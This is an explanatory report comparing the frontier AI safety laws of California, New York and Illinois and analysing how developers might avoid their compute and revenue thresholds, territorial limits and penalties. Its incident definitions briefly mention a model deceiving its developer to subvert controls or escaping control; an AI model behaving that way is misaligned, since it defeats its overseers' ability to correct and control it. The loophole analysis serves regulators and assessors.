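# How AI Developers Could Avoid State Frontier AI Safety Laws: Coverage Tests in California, New York and Illinois

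## The state laws and what avoiding them means

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that places safety and disclosure duties on the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 replaced most of its text. The amended version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though some obligations do not begin until 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort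 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws don't cover most AI companies. They apply to developers of "frontier models", which are defined by a numerical threshold.

### Why compute and revenue

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots are familiar examples. All three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. With small differences in wording, they define a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains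 for New York.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications and additions, used to train a model. Training involves repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error in its output and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. The threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take nearly 3,200 years to reach it, while ten thousand such chips working together would take about 116 days.

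Lawmakers want to reach models that could cause disasters, and they use compute because it is easier to measure than danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of that choice. It came from an expert group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened in 2024, and the legislature cited the group's work when it passed SB 53. The report distinguishes four kinds of quantity on which a threshold could rest: properties of the developer (such as head count), the cost of building the model (which includes compute), the model's measured capabilities, and its impact once people use it. The great advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, for its own budget, whereas test results exist only after training and impact only after release. There are also fairly authoritative methods for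 counting compute, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check a developer's figure independently.

The same experts list several defects of compute thresholds. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and video, use very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. The threshold also doesn't measure how widely a model will spread, and it leaves out the growing share of work that a model does while answering a question. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should not be used alone and works best as an easy first filter for developers who may deserve a closer look.

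Maldonado is more critical in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* and sees no strong technical basis for the threshold. The Biden administration first used 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also derive a small, capable model from a large one at a fraction of the cost, so two equally capable models may face different rules. This objection matters for avoidance because, where training compute is a poor measure of risk, a company can use less of it without reducing the risk.

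The revenue test determines which frontier developers carry the heavier duties. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can pay for safety staff, lawyers and auditors, though a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

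Bommasani and colleagues cautioned that company-size tests can miss small firms with influential models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and catch huge companies in other industries that are merely trying out AI. Applying the compute test first avoids the second problem, because it excludes a retailer with billions in sales but no frontier model before revenue is considered. The first problem partly remains, because a developer with a very capable model and modest sales owes the basic duties but not the heavier ones.

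### What the laws require

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statutes define narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

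Large frontier developers must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statutes list ten topics for it, including the capability levels that would signal danger, the safeguards that apply at each level, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the risks from models used only internally. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

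Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way for people to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. A developer that already includes this information in a longer technical document, such as a system card, meets this requirement.

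Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These are of four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

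### Avoidance, evasion and "avoision"

A company facing such duties can comply, lawfully avoid them, or covertly break the law. It can avoid a duty by arranging its affairs so that the duty never applies. For example, a developer that keeps every model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, whatever its reasons for doing so. A company could covertly break the law by training a model past the threshold and recording a lower figure, or by concealing an incident.

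Lawful avoidance and covert breach can look the same from outside, because in both cases the developer publishes no framework and submits no filing. Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier AI policy in New York, where regulated firms decided for themselves whether a rule applied to them, and warn of "null compliance", meaning that hardly anyone turns out to be in scope. An assessor who finds no filing therefore has to work out why there is none.

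Compliance arbitrage is the practice of arranging a company, its location or its products to fall under the lighter of several legal regimes, or under none. Some of it is innocent, and some of it sits uncomfortably close to a breach. For that uncomfortable part, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, use the word "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion that they take from earlier legal scholarship. They count conduct as avoision if it passes three tests:

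1. It keeps to the letter of the law.
2. It runs against the law's intent.
3. It makes economic sense, for example because it costs less than complying.

Strictly speaking, avoision is lawful under the first test. But nobody knows exactly where the law draws the limit until a court has ruled, and according to the same study, some of its strategies may prove implausible once judges interpret the Act. Until then, a finding of avoision is provisional, unlike a compute figure.

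The second test requires judging what the legislature intended. A startup with $40 million in revenue that trains a frontier model owes only the basic duties, and SB 53's stated aim of sparing smaller companies suggests that this is roughly what California intended. If a rich technology group set up a new company with no sales to run the same training, the group's purpose would plainly conflict with that intent. Whether the text of the law allows the move depends on how broadly the affiliate rule applies.

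On the third test, the balance of costs differs between Europe and the American states. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some AI systems into line with the EU Act, against fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. Firms therefore have reason to avoid the Act's duties, but to do so without breaking the law. New York and Illinois cap civil penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Fines of that size give firms less reason to avoid the law carefully rather than simply break it, although violations can add up and a public enforcement case can harm a company beyond the fine.

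The study then sorts cases into three tiers by how much of the law a company escapes. In the top tier, scope, the law does not apply to the company at all. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which yielded similar plants that did not legally count as genetically modified. In the second tier, exemptions, the law applies in general but exempts a certain activity. Japan, for instance, killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research. In the last tier, categories, the law still covers the company but places it in a class with lighter rules, as when Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

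A developer that stays under 10^26 operations falls outside the state laws. One that exceeds that threshold but stays under $500 million in revenue is still covered, but as a frontier developer rather than a large frontier developer. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research on AI, so a company might try to avoid the law by placing a project at one.

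### Three routes and the order of questions

The ways a company could avoid a legal duty include restructuring, which changes who the developer is, and relocating, which changes where the model is. To restructure, a group might train its model in a subsidiary with little revenue or transfer the model to another firm. Relocating matters in New York because the RAISE Act, in the text of the amending bill from the New York State Senate, applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. This raises the question of whether moving the servers or blocking local customers would be enough to avoid the law.

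A developer might reclassify a model by presenting it as a specialised tool that lacks the generality of a foundation model, or reclassify a release by describing a major upgrade as a minor one that needs no new transparency report. Yew and colleagues foresee a European version. A business that steers someone else's high-risk system through written prompts, without changing its weights, could argue that it has made no "substantial modification" and so has not taken on the original provider's duties, even where the effect is the same as retraining.

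To judge whether any of these moves works, an assessor can put five questions in a fixed order:

1. **Compute.** Has this person trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations? If not, the frontier duties do not arise.
2. **Revenue and control.** Did the developer and its affiliates together take in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year? If not, the basic duties remain and the heavier ones fall away.
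3. **Territory.** Does the model or the developer have the connection to the state that the particular law requires?
4. **Triggering event.** Has something happened that calls for action, such as a deployment, a substantial modification, a critical safety incident or a change of ownership?
5. **Deadline.** When did the clock start, and how long does that state allow?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. Compute comes first because a clear "no" ends the inquiry in all three states and because the figure is available earliest. Revenue can move a company from one class to the other each January even if its models don't change, so an assessor has to check it again every year. The deadline comes last because it depends on the triggering event and the state. Companies that restructure are mostly trying to change the answer about revenue and control, while those that relocate are trying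 to change the answer about territory. Reclassifying can affect the answer about compute or the triggering event, depending on whether the company relabels the model or the release.

### Two expectations about avoidance

Differences between the state laws may encourage avoidance. Yew and colleagues argue that firms facing regulation tend to take the path that costs them least. The three laws differ in how much compliance costs. A developer that could keep its models out of Illinois would avoid paying for a yearly audit and showing an outside auditor its unredacted safety documents. The differences may also grow. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the main definitions, while under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* a different agency will propose changes on its own schedule.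 Maldonado expects that legal definitions of frontier models may diverge further and wants Congress to step in.

The opposing view is that developers would gain little by avoiding a state's law, because the states' definitions are nearly identical. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* that the March 2026 amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely track both. The similarity is deliberate. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald, a local newspaper, reported it as part of a push for the states to build a national framework. On this view, a developer that leaves one state must still produce much the same documents for the other two, and the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks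 before any law required them.

Both views are plausible because they concern different ways of avoiding the laws. Shared definitions make relocating less useful, since the next state applies nearly the same tests, but they make falling outside those definitions more useful, because a developer that stays below 10^26 operations, or whose model is not a foundation model, is outside all three laws. There is not yet enough evidence from practice to settle the matter. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the EU Act and had to reason from older cases in other fields, and two of the three state laws have not taken effect as of early December 2026.

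## Comparing the three laws clause by clause

What a developer could gain by favoring one state over another depends on the wording of the statutes, most of which is the same. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is now part of the state's Business and Professions Code and Labor Code. New York's law is Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes online. Illinois's is Public Act 104-0538, the enacted form of SB 315. Earlier drafts of all three still circulate, and some differ from the enacted laws on who is covered.

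| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Stated only in the registration rule |
| Exemptions | Where the law strictly conflicts with a federal contract | Academic AI research at accredited New York colleges and universities; Empire AI, a research consortium | None comparable |
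| Duties of every frontier developer | Transparency reports, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protections | Same, but no whistleblower protections | Same as California |
| Extra duties of large frontier developers | Framework, risk summaries, anonymous internal reporting channel | Framework, risk summaries, registration | California's duties plus registration and audit |
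| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fees | None | Pro rata share of the cost of running the law | Same, plus any deficit from earlier years |
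| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Main civil penalty (large developers only) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Penalty for not registering | None | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees | Same as New York |

### How the texts converged

California lawmakers narrowed the state's bill as it advanced to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations. As a result,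 only the legislature can now close any loophole companies find in the definition. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

New York's original RAISE Act used a different test. It counted a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. It also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025), on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, in the new year. She signed those changes, bill S 8828, on March 27, 2026. They replaced the cost test and the coverage of distilled models with California's definitions.

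The amendment narrowed New York's law in some ways and expanded it in others. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports a narrower definition of covered developers, lower penalties and a later start. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) stresses the new registration duty and the new office that will administer it. Coverage itself also changed in both directions. A startup that spent $150 million on computing for one frontier model and earned $40 million in sales would have been a large developer with the full set of duties under the December text, but has only the basic duties under the amended one. A group with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model past 10^26 operations for $80 million would have been outside the December text, but is a large frontier developer under the amended one. New York in effect replaced a test of training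 costs with a test of the corporate group's revenue, so a company planning around the law now has a reason to look at its group structure rather than its computing bill.

Dropping distilled models narrows the law. The December text partly addressed Maldonado's objection about cheaply derived models, but the amended definition does not address it at all. The negotiations also removed the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). However, Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that New York also dropped the requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This broadens the law, because the amended definition of catastrophic risk requires only a foreseeable and material risk.

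Some law-firm notes from 2026 still give the old New York test. An assessor can recognize them by references to a $100 million compute cost or to knowledge distillation, or by a start date 90 days after signing, when the December text would have taken effect. A wealthy group with an inexpensive training run could wrongly conclude from such a note that it has no duties, and a heavy-spending startup could wrongly conclude that it has all of them.

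Illinois lawmakers had several models to choose from. A bill that Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026, published by the Illinois General Assembly under the eventual law's title, followed California closely, including a state review of the definitions and a public computing cluster called ILCompute. A House bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, already included third-party audits of large frontier developers. SB 315 includes the audits but not ILCompute. The Senate passed it on May 21, 2026 after four floor amendments, and the legislature finished its work on the bill on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gives the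 votes as 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, according to Dougherty's report from the ceremony, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), although Latham & Watkins date the signing to July 7, a difference that does not affect any of the act's provisions.

### Differences that change who is covered

The most important difference in coverage is territorial. New York requires some presence in the state for any part of its article to apply. Illinois uses similar words only in its registration rule, which prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing. California's act has no territorial clause. Gluck observes that Governor Newsom presented it as a blueprint beyond the state's borders, but that does not settle how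 far a court would apply it.

New York exempts universities only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI, so a university would lose the exemption for a commercial project. California and Illinois have no such exemption, and a university that trained a frontier model in either state could owe the basic duties. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The word "strictly" leaves a company little room to use a federal contract to avoid the act as a whole.

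Illinois also changed the tense in its definition of a frontier developer. In California and New York, the term means a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, and it counts the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. The Illinois definition covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of," such a model, and does not mention intention. A company that finished its last large training run in 2026 and has only sold access since then might argue that it is no longer a frontier developer in Illinois because it no longer trains anything. That reading seems weak, because the Illinois duties to report incidents and publish transparency reports concern models that already exist. However, no court has yet considered the argument, which the wording in California and New York rules out.

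New York and Illinois define a "person" to include any nongovernmental organization or "group of persons acting in concert". California's chapter on frontier models does not define the word. If two companies split one training project, an assessor in New York or Illinois could use the "acting in concert" wording to treat them as a single developer.

These differences may not last. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, and must consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. New York's new office can write regulations, including extra reporting or publication requirements. But those regulations must implement the article, so the office probably can't change the compute or revenue thresholds. Illinois's emergency management agency will recommend changes starting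 January 1, 2029.

The word "developer" can have a different meaning in other AI laws. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, as first enacted, used it for anyone doing business in the state who develops an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one. That definition had no compute threshold, and the law targeted discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A firm that adapts another company's model to screen job applicants could be a developer under that definition but have no obligations under the three frontier laws. Colorado lawmakers postponed the law in 2025, so anyone relying on its definition should check which text is in force.

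### Differences in what a covered developer owes

The remaining differences don't affect which developers are covered, but they change the burden on those that are. Some are too small to influence a company's plans. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference. Illinois requires the risk summaries in a large developer's transparency report to be machine-readable. It also doesn't count sharing a model for research as deployment, while California and New York make an exception only for development and evaluation.

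Start dates matter more. The enacted Illinois text delays only the framework and audit duties until January 2028. Registration, whistleblower protection, transparency reports, incident reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use all begin in 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists only the first two as starting that January. In 2027 a large developer in Illinois must therefore summarize risk assessments carried out under its frontier AI framework before Illinois requires it to have one. A company that already complies in California will have a framework, but one that claims to have no duties under the California and New York laws may not, and could argue that it has nothing to summarize.

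The largest difference is the Illinois audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty begins on April 1. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may insist on safeguards such as reading them only on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

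The audit checks compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, but not with the separate sections on incident reporting and registration. An auditor can find that a registered developer ignores its own framework. But because the company hires the auditor, the audit will not catch a company that wrongly considers itself too small to be covered.

Employees are better placed to do that, because they may know how much computing a training run used or why a group set up a new subsidiary. California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers of any size from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation or a serious danger, while New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent. These protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who only saw the compute figures.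 Both states leave their general whistleblower laws in place for other employees.

New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to register by filing a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement on schedule and whenever ownership of the model changes or the reported facts change materially. The two states require nearly identical contents, including lists of owners. Both publish the names of the developers that have filed, so a competitor or journalist can see who is missing.

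The fees give competitors a reason to look. Each state divides the cost of running its law among the large frontier developers "pro rata", without stating whether the shares depend on revenue, on the number of models or simply on the number of companies. If five companies shared a cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $1 million. If one of them stayed off the list, the other four would pay $1.25 million each. (The $5 million is only an illustration, as neither statute sets a budget.)

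### The penalty gap

All three laws place duties on every frontier developer, but their main civil penalties apply only to large ones. California's codified penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), begins "A large frontier developer that fails", and the Illinois section opens the same way. New York's section allows the Attorney General to seek a penalty "where a large frontier developer fails" to do what the article requires. All three sections penalize missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. Illinois also penalizes a missing audit.

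A startup with $40 million in revenue breaks the law in any of the three states whose law covers it if it releases a frontier model without a transparency report or conceals a critical safety incident. But the Attorney General cannot fine it under these sections, so staying below $500 million in revenue also removes the main fine for ignoring the basic duties. An assessor should record separately whether a company is in breach and whether it faces a penalty under the act.

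Smaller developers face some other consequences, though none directly punishes them for simply failing to publish or report. In California, employees can sue any frontier developer for retaliation, and a court may issue an injunction and award attorney's fees. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Illinois bars private lawsuits over violations of SB 315 itself, but it amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid employers from retaliating over good-faith reports of such violations. All three laws leave remedies under other laws intact, so a state could try to use its general rules on deceptive business practices against a small developer that misleads the public.

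### The cost of not registering

In New York and Illinois, a company that fails to register faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it should have paid. The regulator imposes the penalty after notice and a hearing, without going to court. Over a year, the penalty comes to $365,000 in one state and $730,000 in both. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that could have to register, that is about 0.07 percent of revenue for one state and 0.15 percent for both. Penalties in one state would total $1 million after 1,000 days, or more than two and a half years.

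The penalty clause is also poorly drafted. It applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but neither law defines that term. The laws define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", and the drafters seem to have combined the two. The sensible reading is a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because the clause punishes the lack of a filing "as required by this section" and only large frontier developers have to file. A company contesting a fine could still argue that "large" must add something, that the statute gives no measure of a model's size, and that courts tend to read penalties narrowly. New York's clause also refers only to operating such a model "in part" in the state, while the duty to register covers operating one "in whole or in part". Read literally, the penalty would miss a model that operates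 entirely in New York, which the legislature almost certainly did not intend.

The daily penalty is added to any others. The Attorney General's list includes failure to "publish or transmit" a required document, and a disclosure statement filed with the state is arguably such a document. If it is, a developer could owe up to $1.365 million in one state for a first year without registration, or about 0.27 percent of $500 million. If the failure counted as a later violation, the maximum would be $3.365 million.

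A company that stays unregistered because it denies being covered will probably have skipped the other documents too. Suppose that in one year it fails to publish a framework and one transparency report, and fails to send four quarterly summaries of internal risk. If each document is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $6 million in California. In New York it is $16 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the five subsequent ones. That is 3.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold, and far more than the registration penalty. Actual penalties would depend on severity, and the New York and Illinois laws do not specify whether a violation counts as "subsequent" before the state has penalized an earlier one.

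Both states phrase registration as a condition of operating a frontier model, but neither act gives the regulator an express power to shut down a developer that hasn't registered. Gluck's comparison lists injunctive and declaratory relief among New York's remedies, but the amending bill published by the New York State Senate provides only for civil penalties. Unless an Attorney General can obtain an injunction under some other law, a large developer could choose to pay $1,000 a day to stay off the public list.

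## Counting training compute against the threshold

A company owes none of these duties until it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers usually estimate the number of operations rather than measure it, and the three laws do not prescribe a method.

### Estimating the figure

The standard estimate is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

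Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, a chip performs about six operations per parameter: one multiplication, one addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The token count includes repeats, so a developer that trains on the same 10 trillion tokens twice counts 20 trillion.

Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's blocks. Only the parameters that a token passes through, called active parameters, belong in the formula. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 400 billion × 30 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. An assessor who used all 2 trillion parameters would get 3.6 × 10^26 and wrongly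 conclude that the model was above it.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. If this stage takes another 3 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, which is 2 percent over the threshold, so the model is a frontier model.

That margin is much smaller than the error in the formula. The formula leaves out some operations, such as those that relate the tokens of a long passage to one another, and any work that the chips repeat. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, which can raise the six operations to about eight. The first stage of the example would then take 9.6 × 10^25 operations instead of 7.2 × 10^25. The repeated operations probably count, since the statutes refer to a model "trained using" a quantity of computing power, though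 a developer could object that they add nothing to the model.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they actually reach. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, running for 120 days, perform 8.3 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent of peak and 1.04 × 10^26 at 50 percent. A developer near the threshold could therefore get an estimate below it by assuming a lower share.

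New York's new office could remove that choice by adopting a rule on how to count operations. The amending bill seems to give it the power to do so (New York State Senate, 2026). Until a state adopts such a rule, an estimate within about 20% of 10^26 operations should not be used to decide whether a model is over or under the threshold without the underlying records.

### What the aggregation clause counts

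Each law contains a sentence, nearly identical in all three, on what goes into the total. In the version that the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces, the quantity "shall include computing for the original training run". It also includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Most of these words matter in a close case:

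- **"Shall include"** normally introduces a list that may be incomplete. Computing that the clause doesn't mention could still count if the developer used it to train the model.
- **"The original training run"** is singular, and the clause does not specify who must have carried it out.
- **"Any subsequent"** takes in every later stage. If a developer spends 7.2 × 10^25 operations on a first version and 2 × 10^25 on each of two successors built from it, the third version reaches 1.12 × 10^26. Giving each version a new name does not restart the count. Two sister versions that each branch off the first would stay at 9.2 × 10^25, because neither builds on the other.
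- **"Other material modifications"** extends the clause to techniques that lawmakers did not list.
- **"The developer applies"** limits the later stages to the developer's own work.
- **"A preceding foundation model"** could be anyone's, since the drafters wrote "a" and not "its".

The wording gives firm answers for only some kinds of computing.

| Computing | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own original run | Yes |
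| Its later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Answering customers' questions | No |
| Generating answers during reinforcement learning | Probably |
| Abandoned runs | Probably not |
| Training a separate teacher model | Probably not |
| Generating synthetic training data | Unsettled |
| Another company's original run | Unsettled |

A developer that continues training an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, may have to count another company's training run toward the threshold. Suppose company A trained such a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 3 × 10^25. If A's run counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. Davis Polk, a law firm, reads the threshold as including original runs and later training applied to a preceding model. Morrison Foerster reads it in much the same way in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align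 More Closely with California*. Neither firm addresses whether the original run must be the developer's own.

In California and New York the answer may not matter to B, because a frontier developer must also be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. B has used only 3 × 10^25 operations, and A stopped at 8 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, then, there could be a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody would owe the duties. An Attorney General could reply that the threshold includes the original run, so B "used" A's computing power by building on it, but that stretches the word.

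B's position is weaker in Illinois. The text the Illinois General Assembly enacted covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and does not specify how much of that power the person must have supplied. On a broad reading, however, a student who spends $50 adjusting a downloaded model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. Courts tend to avoid readings with such results, and might count only the developer's own computing or treat a small adjustment as not "material".

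The gap is of little use to two companies that plan together to use it, at least in New York and Illinois, because the laws there define a "person" to include a group acting in concert. It is more useful to a company that downloads another developer's model without coordinating with that developer.

The line between reinforcement learning and synthetic data can also affect whether a model crosses the threshold. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them at about six. If it trains on every token it writes, writing takes a quarter of the reinforcement learning computing. Excluding that quarter lowers the total in the worked example from 1.02 × 10^26 to 9.45 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes the writing, since the method can't work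 without it.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for later use in training. Producing it takes the same kind of operations as training, but the clause doesn't mention it. A developer could have its model write millions of answers, fine-tune on the best ones and record the compute used to generate all the answers as data preparation. For a borderline model, that could determine whether the law applies. The text doesn't clearly prohibit this, although the open-ended "include" gives a regulator some basis for counting that compute.

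Failed runs are easier to classify. A run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy is the same run, so the compute lost in the crash probably counts. If the developer abandons a run and starts again from scratch, the abandoned run did not train the final model. The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was clearer on this point because its cost test covered only "the final training run".

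### Distilled and other derived models

In distillation, the larger model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student. A student with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about 6 percent of the threshold. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generated all 15 trillion tokens, that would take another 1.2 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice as many as the student's training, and bring the total to 1.83 × 10^25. The student could cross the threshold only if the operations that trained the teacher also count.

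Under New York's original text, a distilled model was a frontier model if its teacher was one and its own compute cost exceeded $5 million at average published cloud prices. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours to train the student. That would cost $8.75 million at an illustrative $2 an hour, making the student a frontier model, but only about $4.4 million at $1 an hour, which is below the threshold.

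That rule had limited reach because the original duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A laboratory that distilled its own expensive teacher model would have owed duties for the student model too, but an outside company that spent $8.75 million distilling someone else's model would have owed none if it had trained no other frontier models.

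Under the amended text, which dropped the rule, the student is a frontier model only if distillation is a "material modification" of the teacher. Distillation fits that term poorly, because the teacher's weights do not change and the student has its own. Dropping the rule also suggests that lawmakers did not intend distillation alone to make a model a frontier model, but this is only modest evidence, because they replaced the whole article to match California's.

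Maldonado lists other ways to derive a low-compute model from a high-compute one: quantization, which stores the weights less precisely; pruning, which removes some of them; and sparse upcycling, which turns an existing model into a mixture of experts. All of these alter or reuse existing weights, so they fit the words "modifications" to "a preceding foundation model" much better than distillation does. The legal result can therefore depend on the technique. If a developer prunes its 1.02 × 10^26 model down to 70 billion parameters, the smaller model is still a frontier model, because the original training run counts. If the developer instead distills the same model into a new one of that size, the count is 6.3 × 10^24, even though the two small models could be equally capable.

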